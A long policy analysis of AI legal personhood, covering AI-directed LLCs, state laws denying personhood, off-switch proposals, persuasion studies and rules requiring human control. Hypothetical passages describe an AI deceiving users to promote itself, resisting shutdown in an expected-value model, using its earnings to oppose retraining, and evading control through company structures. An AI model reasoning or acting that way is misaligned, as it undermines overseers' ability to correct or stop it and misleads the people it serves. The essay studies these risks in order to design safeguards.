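Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* argues that the rich have used the fiction of corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid accountability. Center for American Progress' *The Corporate Power Reset That Makes Citizens United Irrelevant* similarly argues that because states decide what powers companies have, they could stop giving them the power to spend money on politics. In *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs*, Moore thinks Congress could help by resetting corporate powers too. He would also restrict super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited money for independent spending.

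On the opposing view, wealth and organisation produce political power whatever legal form their holders take. The British unions that got Parliament to change the law in 1906 were not corporations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated super PACs and other political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and individuals such as Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen. If companies lost the power to spend on elections, the individual donors would keep it, because the Supreme Court has protected independent spending by individuals since 1976.

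Both views are partly right, since companies help build the fortunes that individuals later spend. But the reform would affect AI systems more than human owners. Andreessen could take money out of a company and spend it on politics himself. An AI system that directs a company has no money of its own, so it would need a human to spend the money for it. Federal law bans donations in another person's name, so the human would be taking a legal risk. AI personhood would remove this obstacle by letting the system own the money.

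Delaware could apply the reform to AI companies now by leaving political spending out of their powers when it creates them. A company that wanted to spend would probably challenge this under *Citizens United*. If the state lost, it would have to rely on disclosure.

Money also doesn't guarantee influence. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI industry's super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties.

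### Speech without a human speaker

American law has not settled whether the Constitution protects what an AI system writes when no human chose the words. The question came up in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbots, killed himself. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) reports that the company's lawyers argued that the First Amendment "protects all speech regardless of source". That argument resembles the first ground Kennedy gave in *Citizens United*.

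In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She said she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech" at that stage, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided whether such output is speech. Ehrett, a lawyer who opposes AI personhood, thinks the general direction of First Amendment law still favours protecting it.

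The strongest argument that the First Amendment protects AI output relies on the rights of readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Americans who wanted to read the propaganda had First Amendment rights, even though the foreign governments that produced it had none to assert. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that users' rights protect AI output in the same way.

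Salib favours other AI rights but argued in 2024 that AI output is not protected speech. He reasoned that when a chatbot explains how to make a poison, neither its developer nor its user is trying to say those particular words. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in a 2024 case about social media. She asked whether any human with First Amendment rights has chosen to remove posts if a platform leaves an AI model to decide which ones are hateful.

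If readers' rights protect AI output, an AI system gains the protection without being a legal person, but someone with rights must bring the case. If a state bans the translation system's essays on court reform, the system cannot sue, but a subscriber or the company that publishes the essays can. A court that followed Salib might allow the ban, and personhood would then matter if it included free speech rights.

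### Persuasion by chatbot

AI systems can influence voters whatever courts decide about the systems' rights. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

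Ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Winners of an online persuasion tournament shifted it by 7.2 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 12.9. The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win £1,000.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, 4.1 points behind the AI's. But when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in an ordinary conversation, compared with 12 when it had to slow down. The total number of claims predicted better than the number of accurate claims how far people changed their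 minds.

Another experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions faded, leaving 1.9 points after five to ten months, when the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI's nor the fundraisers' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part, and few voters would spend 14 minutes reading political messages from a stranger. These results are strong evidence that AI systems can out-argue experts in writing, but weaker evidence that they can swing an election.

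Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI systems which side to argue, so the experiments show that deployers can use these systems to gain influence. A party with the best model could use it in place of canvassers. A developer that supplied both parties could have even more influence, because it could decide which positions its model would refuse to defend.

An AI system could use the same skill for its own benefit. For example, the translation system could promote its own services by telling everyone who asked that human interpreters make more mistakes than they do. This would work only if enough people asked, and the developer might notice and retrain the system. The experiments did not test whether AI systems do this without instructions. Personhood would add little to the skill, but it might make it harder for the developer to correct the system.

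### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humans could lose political power without any AI system seizing it, a process they called gradual disempowerment. In Jedlička's summary of the argument (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI systems would replace humans in work, culture and government as they became better at each, and institutions would slowly stop serving human interests. Governments need their citizens' work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if AI systems did the work.

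On this argument, legal personhood hardly matters, because an AI system doesn't need rights to replace a civil servant. The minister who approves the change may save money.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risk of AI takeover, doubts that all humans would lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the power that most people lose will go to the few humans who own capital or control governments and AI companies. Humans would still have some income after losing their wages, because they would still own the capital. He also asks why AI systems would come to own capital. A human can let an AI system invest her money without supervision, so she can stay competitive without giving it the money.

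Davidson's reply gives legal status a larger role than the original argument does. He mentions AI property rights, combined with wages, as one way to fill the missing step. Even then, he thinks humans would probably stay richer than AI systems, because copying would push AI wages down to the cost of computing and governments could tax AI income at more than 50%. But one of the protections he relies on would be weaker if personhood let AI systems keep returns on capital as well as wages.

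Ownership also protects people only if they can tell when to use their rights as owners. Suppose a woman follows her AI adviser's investment and voting advice for 20 years because it is usually better than her own judgment. She can dismiss the adviser at any time, but she may no longer be able to recognise bad advice. Davidson answers that she could ask a truthful AI system, but this assumes that someone has learned to build one and that she would choose to use it.

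Jedlička objects instead that these scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out resistance, such as strikes, new parties or open conflict. The backlash against the AI industry's election spending is a small example of this. Addressing the worry that AI-run companies will disempower humans, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) similarly point out in *How to Count AIs* that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

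That power is valuable while voters can form their own views. A single conversation that still shifts opinion by 1.9 points several months later leaves them largely free to do so. Someone who discusses politics with the same system every day might change more, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the effect in practice may depend on how often people talk to AI. If the effects build up, keeping the vote for humans would protect them less than Arbel, Goldstein and Salib suggest.

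### Challenging the state in court

Legal status clearly matters in litigation, unlike in persuasion. The US Constitution forbids the government from depriving any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. Courts have long applied the protection of property to companies. If the government freezes Harbor Translations' bank account, the company can demand a hearing. If the company owns its computers and its copy of the model, it could probably also challenge an order to destroy them.

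But the company would be defending its property. If its directors decided to delete the model themselves, the model would have no claim against them. A constitutional right to due process would not protect an AI person from a private developer either, because that right restricts governments. The constitutional ban on slavery does apply to private owners, so an AI system would gain much more if courts treated it like a human than if they treated it like a company.

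American courts have so far refused to extend such rights to animals. In the 2010s lawyers asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, using habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. An appeals court refused because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Ehrett thinks the same reasoning excludes AI systems. The argument seems weaker for them, because an AI system that owned money could pay damages, and some can already follow written rules. A court could still decide that only humans qualify.

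### An off-switch for AI persons

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* names the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Harari, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark as worried that AI rights would outlaw the switch humans need to stop a dangerous system. Heather Alexander, a legal scholar, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, wrote the paper in October 2026 to answer them. They are concerned with future AI systems that the law would treat as natural persons, not with AI-run companies. Their argument has four steps:

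1. An AI system that was a natural person would have a right to go on existing.
2. Switching it off does not end its existence if someone saves its current state and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.
3. So an off-switch limits only its liberty, and governments may limit liberty through fair procedures, as they do when they quarantine the sick or commit dangerous patients to hospital.
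4. Protecting humans from catastrophic harm is a strong enough reason to do it.

Premise 1 is their working assumption. Premise 2 makes the argument different from one about humans, because nobody can safely pause a person. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which suggests storage is affordable.

Alexander and Simon's discussion of fair procedure relies on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the money, the risk of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. It held that the government could stop the payments first and hold the hearing later.

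Suppose a monitor warns that the translation system is about to disable a hospital's network. If the suspension turned out to be a mistake, the system might lose a week of work, but waiting for a hearing might lead to deaths. A court would very probably let the government suspend the system before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted something similar in 1908, when it let Chicago officials seize and destroy spoiled poultry before giving the owner a hearing.

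*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* proposes that a trusted AI system without personhood do the monitoring. After a suspension, a board of humans and AI persons would review the case, and an agent the suspended system had chosen in advance would represent it. At regular intervals, the government would have to justify keeping the system off. It might also have to check whether new safety methods could make the system safe to restart, because Alexander and Simon accept that an indefinite suspension is the same as deletion.

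### How long the state could keep a system off

The argument is convincing for a short emergency but much less so for a long suspension. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that once doctors no longer considered a man mentally ill, Louisiana could not keep him in a psychiatric hospital just because he might be dangerous. Five years later it let Kansas confine sexual offenders after their sentences, but only if a mental abnormality made it hard for them to control themselves. The government would have to persuade a court that having dangerous goals is comparable to such an abnormality. It might succeed, but the precedents Alexander and Simon cite do not guarantee that.

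It would also be hard to prove that a particular system is dangerous. Imagine 100,000 AI persons, of which 100 are dangerous. A monitor detects 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would suspend 99 dangerous systems and 999 harmless ones, so only 9% of the suspended systems would be dangerous. The Supreme Court requires "clear and convincing" evidence before a state can commit someone to a psychiatric hospital, and a 9% chance of danger is far below that. The board would need much better evidence to keep any of these systems suspended. Alexander and Simon say that predicting danger may be the most controversial part of their proposal.

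They also argue that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities, but this is doubtful for a system that has to cover its own running costs. If a cheaper rival takes the translation system's clients during a suspension, the system may be unable to pay for its computers when it restarts. Its agent could reasonably tell the board that a two-year suspension would ruin it.

Alexander and Simon think that a legal guarantee of survival would make AI systems more willing to accept being switched off. Suppose a system values continued operation at 100 and has a 20% chance of successfully resisting. If being switched off means deletion, resisting is worth 20 and accepting is worth 0, so it resists. With the guarantee, a harmless system might expect a 90% chance of a quick restart. Accepting is then worth 90, so it cooperates. A dangerous system might expect only a 10% chance, so accepting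 is worth 10 and it still resists. The guarantee therefore works best for the systems that least need switching off, unless dangerous systems expect the board to make mistakes or to find a way to reform them.

Developers also need to do more than pause their systems. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel warns that even partial legal protection would hinder testing, confinement, involuntary modification and shutdown. Premise 2 covers only shutdown. Retraining might change the goals and character that made the system a person.

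*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* compares compulsory retraining to psychiatric treatment and says courts should examine it very strictly. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed a prison to medicate a dangerous, mentally ill prisoner against his will if the treatment was in his medical interest. It would be hard to show that a system benefits from losing its goals. Today a developer can retrain the translation system overnight without asking anyone. If the system were a natural person, the developer might need a court's permission, and the system could use its earnings to oppose the retraining.

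## Laws that deny AI personhood and rules that require human control

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. None of these laws would stop an AI system from directing an ordinary company, so AI could still gain wealth and influence without being a legal person. For this reason, some people who want to limit AI power now propose rules about who controls companies instead.

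### Four enacted laws and several bills

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. Its sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, was mostly worried about animals and nature. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reports that she warned her colleagues about trees that own themselves and an orangutan that was supposed to keep its foreign personhood in Florida. The statute says that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". Her first draft said "animals", which could have included humans, and did not mention companies, which are arguably inanimate objects. Days later she added the word "nonhuman" and a clause preserving the status of any business entity that Idaho law recognised before July 2022.

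Under a 2024 Utah law, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" artificial intelligence or ten other categories, including weather and plants. Governmental entities include the courts and the legislature. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, so it rules out both human-like and company-like status for AI systems.

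The other two states, North Dakota and Tennessee, changed how their codes define "person". Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and left a general definition for interpreting the state's code, although Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) described the law as a ban. On Liebman's reading, a North Dakota judge could in theory still recognise an AI as a person under judge-made law, though it would be a bold ruling. Tennessee's law, enacted in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition, according to FastDemocracy.

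AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills to ban AI personhood in 12 states since 2022, including the four that passed. Oklahoma's House approved a ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but the bill did not become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) says the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, may bring back some of his AI proposals. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

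*Ohio House Bill 469* would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood", and *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws* (2026) notes that it would also bar them from being managers or owning property. AI Frontiers describes similar bills in Missouri and Wisconsin, neither of which had become law by September. Ohio's bill will lapse at the end of December unless the legislature passes it.

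### An AI-directed LLC under these laws

Suppose Harbor Translations is an ordinary LLC with three human members. Its operating agreement requires the company to follow the translation system's decisions unless all three members agree to overrule them. The system chooses the clients, sets the prices and spends the revenue. One of the members signs any document that needs a signature.

Utah's law doesn't affect this arrangement. The LLC owns the money and makes the contracts, so no court has to recognise any right of the AI system. Idaho's law expressly preserves companies like Harbor. AI Frontiers notes that the enacted laws don't address whether non-persons can run corporations.

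The abstract of LoPucki's article credits Bayern with showing that anyone can "confer legal personhood" on an algorithm by putting it in control of an LLC. An opponent of the company could argue that, if this is literally true, Utah officials might be granting personhood to AI whenever they register such an LLC. The argument probably fails, because Utah's definition is about rights and obligations, and Harbor's system has neither. It cannot sue a client or stop the members from unanimously dismissing it. The argument would be a little more persuasive against a zero-member LLC, since a judge who already doubted that such a company could exist might welcome another reason to say so.

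Tennessee's definition has one practical effect, which is to prevent Harbor from appointing its AI system as manager. LLC statutes typically define a manager as a "person", and Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, explains that the managers of a corporation must be humans, while those of other firms can be any legal person. If AI systems were legal persons, Harbor could therefore make the appointment without any change to LLC law. The sponsors had such appointments in mind, since *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House GOP, 2026) mentions AI-powered robots that companies had named as chief executives. But Harbor's system doesn't need a title, because the members can be the managers on paper and follow the system's decisions, as their agreement requires.

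Ohio's bill could be avoided in the same way, because the LLC would own the property and humans would hold the posts. To stop Harbor, a court would have to treat the system as a manager in fact. Some countries already treat people this way. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Australia's Corporations Act, which treats anyone who takes part in a corporation's decision-making as an officer, so a human can't escape an officer's duties just by refusing the title. An Ohio court could borrow the idea, but it would then have to decide how much a company can rely on software before the software becomes its manager, and whether, for example, a program that sets all of an airline's fares would qualify.

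### What a bare denial still does

According to AI Frontiers, these laws mainly constrain judges, who could otherwise recognise AI persons without waiting for a legislature. Getting that recognition from a court would be difficult anyway. American courts have rejected personhood for animals, and Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, notes that no court has granted it to AI. Preventing judges from recognising AI persons could still matter later, because state law governs most property and contracts, the parts of personhood most useful for building wealth. However, a state can't stop Congress from recognising AI persons or federal courts from deciding who is a person under the US Constitution.

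A state law can also affect AI persons created elsewhere. If another country made an AI system a legal person, Utah's courts could not recognise its status. Idaho's statute bars granting AI personhood "in the state of Idaho", which leaves more room to argue that its courts could recognise a status granted abroad. Idaho protects business entities that its law recognised before July 2022, but this may not cover an Argentine automated company, which would be a newer type. Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of corporations operated through AI.

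Many supporters of these laws care more about liability. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to the Regulatory Review. Chesterman gives the example of a carmaker that tells an injured pedestrian to collect from the self-driving car, which owns nothing. Kalantry considers requiring AIs with legal personhood to hold insurance or assets, but objects that the developer would still have more money than it had set aside for the AIs.

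Denying AI systems personhood prevents the problem in the earlier example, where a patient was left $400,000 short because a jury had put most of the blame on an AI person that couldn't pay its share. Under a law like Utah's, an AI system has no obligations, so a jury would presumably have to divide the blame among humans and companies, and the patient would be more likely to collect the full amount. But AI systems have no obligations in the other 46 states either, so for now the law guards against a mistake that a court or legislature might make later.

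It also doesn't settle whether the developer, the owner or the user should pay, and it leaves limited liability unchanged, so in Utah the hospital would still not recover most of its $3 million claim against Harbor. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these bills, argues that a blanket ban does nothing to sharpen corporate accountability. That seems right, since a firm that wants a liability shield for its AI system can form an LLC for a few hundred dollars.

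### Requiring a human in control

Hoel and Aguirre, who wrote the paper on machine corporations, would regulate control directly. Markovic reports that they would require every company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction to name at least one human who has "real control" and answers for the company's conduct. This requirement would apply to Harbor whether or not the law recognized AI personhood.

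The effect of requiring "real control" depends on how the term is defined. It might mean that a named human can overrule or replace the AI system at any time. Harbor's present agreement would fail that test, because one loyal member can block the other two. The members could fix this by changing one clause, which would put the system in Luna's position at Andon Market, where the humans who let it run the shop can also remove it. Such a rule would take away the security an AI system needs to use money for its own ends. Most automated firms would have to change almost nothing, because their owners can already switch the software off.

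A stricter rule might require a human to approve the system's decisions. If Harbor made 10,000 decisions a day about prices, staff and purchases, and each took a minute to check, it would need about 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. At $60,000 each, they would cost more than $1.2 million a year. Online retailers and trading firms would have the same problem, even if nobody thought their software dangerous. A legislature could require approval only for large payments or for new companies, which one person might manage. Approval would also provide little control if the reviewer automatically approved every decision.

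A human's power to remove the AI system therefore seems a better legal minimum, though it works only if the human is willing to use it. Weaker requirements can go wrong. Germany and Britain already require a human director for their usual kinds of company, but they don't require that the director be able to resist whoever gives the instructions.

### A register of AI agents

Hoel and Aguirre would also create a national registry that gives each AI agent an identifier, like a car's licence plate, linking it to a human supervisor. If an agent emptied a client's account, the police could look up its supervisor and question them. The registry would be useful mainly where someone checks the identifiers. Banks and large websites could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but an agent trading with another unregistered agent would have no reason to show an identifier.

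It is also unclear what should carry the plate. Harbor's translation system might run as 200 copies on Monday and 3,000 on Tuesday, and each copy starts smaller programs for particular jobs and deletes them afterwards. The registry would change by the minute if every copy needed a plate, but a single plate for the model would be shared by thousands of unrelated businesses.

*How to Count AIs* proposes avoiding this problem by registering a company instead of the software. Humans would own this company, called an "A-corp", and AI systems would run it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, an A-corp's founders would have to disclose its beneficial owners, and changes of ownership would go on a public record. A victim could then sue the A-corp without working out which copy did the damage. The proposal also relies on the assumption that AI systems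 need money for computing whatever their goals, so copies that share an A-corp's funds have a reason not to lose them in lawsuits. This incentive is weaker if the same system controls many A-corps, as in the earlier example of 100 small companies.

Hoel and Aguirre would add a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read, and would make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm. These rules would help an investigator find out what Harbor's system was trying to do, but would not by themselves give anyone the power to stop it.

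### Using the banks

Hoel and Aguirre's plan also relies on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. National laws apply those standards mostly through banks, which have to identify the humans behind a company. Hoel and Aguirre suggest that updated standards could cut machine corporations off from the banking system.

The update would have to change the question banks ask. Under current rules, banks ask which human owns or controls the company, and a nominee such as Victor can answer truthfully. A bank might instead ask who makes the company's decisions and whether a human can overrule them. Harbor's members would then have to show their operating agreement, lie about it or do without an account.

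This seems more promising than another register, because almost every business that pays rent or staff needs a bank. But banks would have to apply the rule carefully, and the banks that Findley and his colleagues tested hardly distinguished risky customers from ordinary ones. The rule would also do little about an AI system that kept its money in a crypto wallet and never needed dollars.

### A global ban on autonomous corporations

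Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, has suggested that fully autonomous corporations may need a global ban. A ban that covered only companies no human could stop would be narrower than Hoel and Aguirre's rule. It would clearly cover a zero-member LLC, but whether it covered Harbor would depend on how the law treated three members who can stop the system only if they agree to.

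| Type of law | Example | Effect on Harbor Translations |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of personhood | Idaho and Utah | None |
| Definition of "person" | North Dakota and Tennessee | The AI system can't formally be the manager, but can still make the decisions |
| Ban on AI systems owning property or managing companies | Ohio's bill | The same, unless courts extend it to systems that manage in fact |
| Required human control | Hoel and Aguirre's proposal | The members must change the agreement so that a named human can overrule the system |
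| Ban on fully autonomous companies | Ball's suggestion | Unclear, because the members can stop the system only if they all agree |

A single country's ban would be easy to avoid if other countries chartered such companies and the rest let them trade. Argentina is advertising for this business, but The Next Web reports that its bill still requires a human representative and a human promoter. Its government might therefore say that its automated companies are not fully autonomous. A treaty banning fully autonomous companies would first need an agreed definition of them.

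### Paid humans and foreign charters

Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. There is a precedent on Sark, an island in the English Channel whose population of fewer than 600 held an estimated 15,000 company directorships in the late 1990s. Every one of those companies had a human director, but in many cases that director could have known very little about the company.

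Personal liability would make the job less attractive, but mostly to people with money. Suppose Harbor has a 1% chance each year of causing a $3 million loss that its responsible human must pay. Someone with $5 million would expect to lose $30,000 a year and would charge at least that much to take the job. Someone with $50,000 can lose only $50,000, so her expected loss is $500 a year. The AI system would save money by hiring her, but if the loss occurred, the victims would get almost nothing.

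A legislature could require the responsible human to carry insurance, limit how many companies one person can answer for, and threaten prison for people who only pretend to be in control. Insurance is probably the most useful of these, because an insurer that has to pay Harbor's claims has a reason to check whether the human can really stop the system. These measures would make it much harder to fill 15,000 directorships, though they would not make the human braver or more competent.

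Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one jurisdiction can restrict companies formed in another. Existing law partly answers this. In 2008, Germany's highest civil court applied German partnership law to a company chartered in Switzerland but run from Germany, refusing to treat it as a Swiss company. A country could similarly refuse to recognise a foreign company that had no human in control. But Germany's rule depends on where a company has its head office, and Harbor's might be a rented server that moves every week.

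American states have less freedom to do this to each other's companies. They can require an out-of-state company to register before doing local business, and could make it name a human in control when it registers. But in 1974 the US Supreme Court ruled that Mississippi couldn't close its courts to an unregistered Tennessee cotton merchant whose business was interstate commerce. If Harbor sold translations over the internet from Virginia to a hospital in Ohio, it could probably rely on that decision. A national rule would therefore have to come from Congress.

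### What a ban might give up

Critics of the bans argue that AI systems are safer inside a regulated legal form than outside it. Delaware's sponsors make this argument for their artificial intelligence company, which they think would keep autonomous businesses from moving offshore. But a law that only denies AI personhood doesn't conflict with their plan, because under Delaware's draft the company is the legal person and the AI agent only manages it. Delaware could adopt both Utah's statute and the draft. Hoel and Aguirre's requirement needn't conflict with the draft either, if the company that owns the business names a human who can shut the agent down.

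The same is true of several academic proposals. The A-corp has human owners and would itself be the legal person. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, favours "limited legal personhood" because humans may soon be unable to trace an AI system's actions to anyone who really decided on them. His design puts the system in an operating company with a restricted purpose, inside a holding company. Humans control the holding company, which is ultimately liable. He is developing a pilot with ordinary limited companies in the European Union, which suggests the plan needs little new law.

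Rhee's proposal does need legal personhood, which would let AI systems manage private, noncorporate firms. He expects this to create more economic value. Tennessee's definition would prevent an AI system from being appointed manager, but it is less clear that it would prevent the added value, because Harbor can already get the system's decisions without appointing it. The main loss might be clarity about who owes a manager's duties.

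AI Frontiers describes a benefit that depends more directly on AI personhood. An AI system with its own goals and money might obey the law to keep them, and a judge could bar one that broke the law from buying computing power. This would be a serious penalty if the system could not act through copies or other companies. Even if a dangerous system had no rights, a court might be able to order data centres not to serve it, so personhood would do more to give the system a reason to comply than to increase the court's power to punish it. AI Frontiers accepts that the overall effect on AI behaviour is uncertain, and that legal rights might help a rogue system accumulate power.

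The Regulatory Review's stronger objection is that legislatures are making a lasting decision before the science of AI minds is settled. It notes that none of the laws or bills it surveyed has a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless legislators renewed it. It suggests a ten-year sunset, or an automatic review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. A later legislature could still repeal the laws by an ordinary vote, but someone would have to campaign for repeal, and few voters are likely to ask for AI personhood.

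AI Frontiers prefers narrower bans, such as bans on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. The bank-account ban would affect Harbor far more than any of the four laws now in force. It would also affect every firm that lets software pay its suppliers, so the legislature would have to decide which payments still needed a human.
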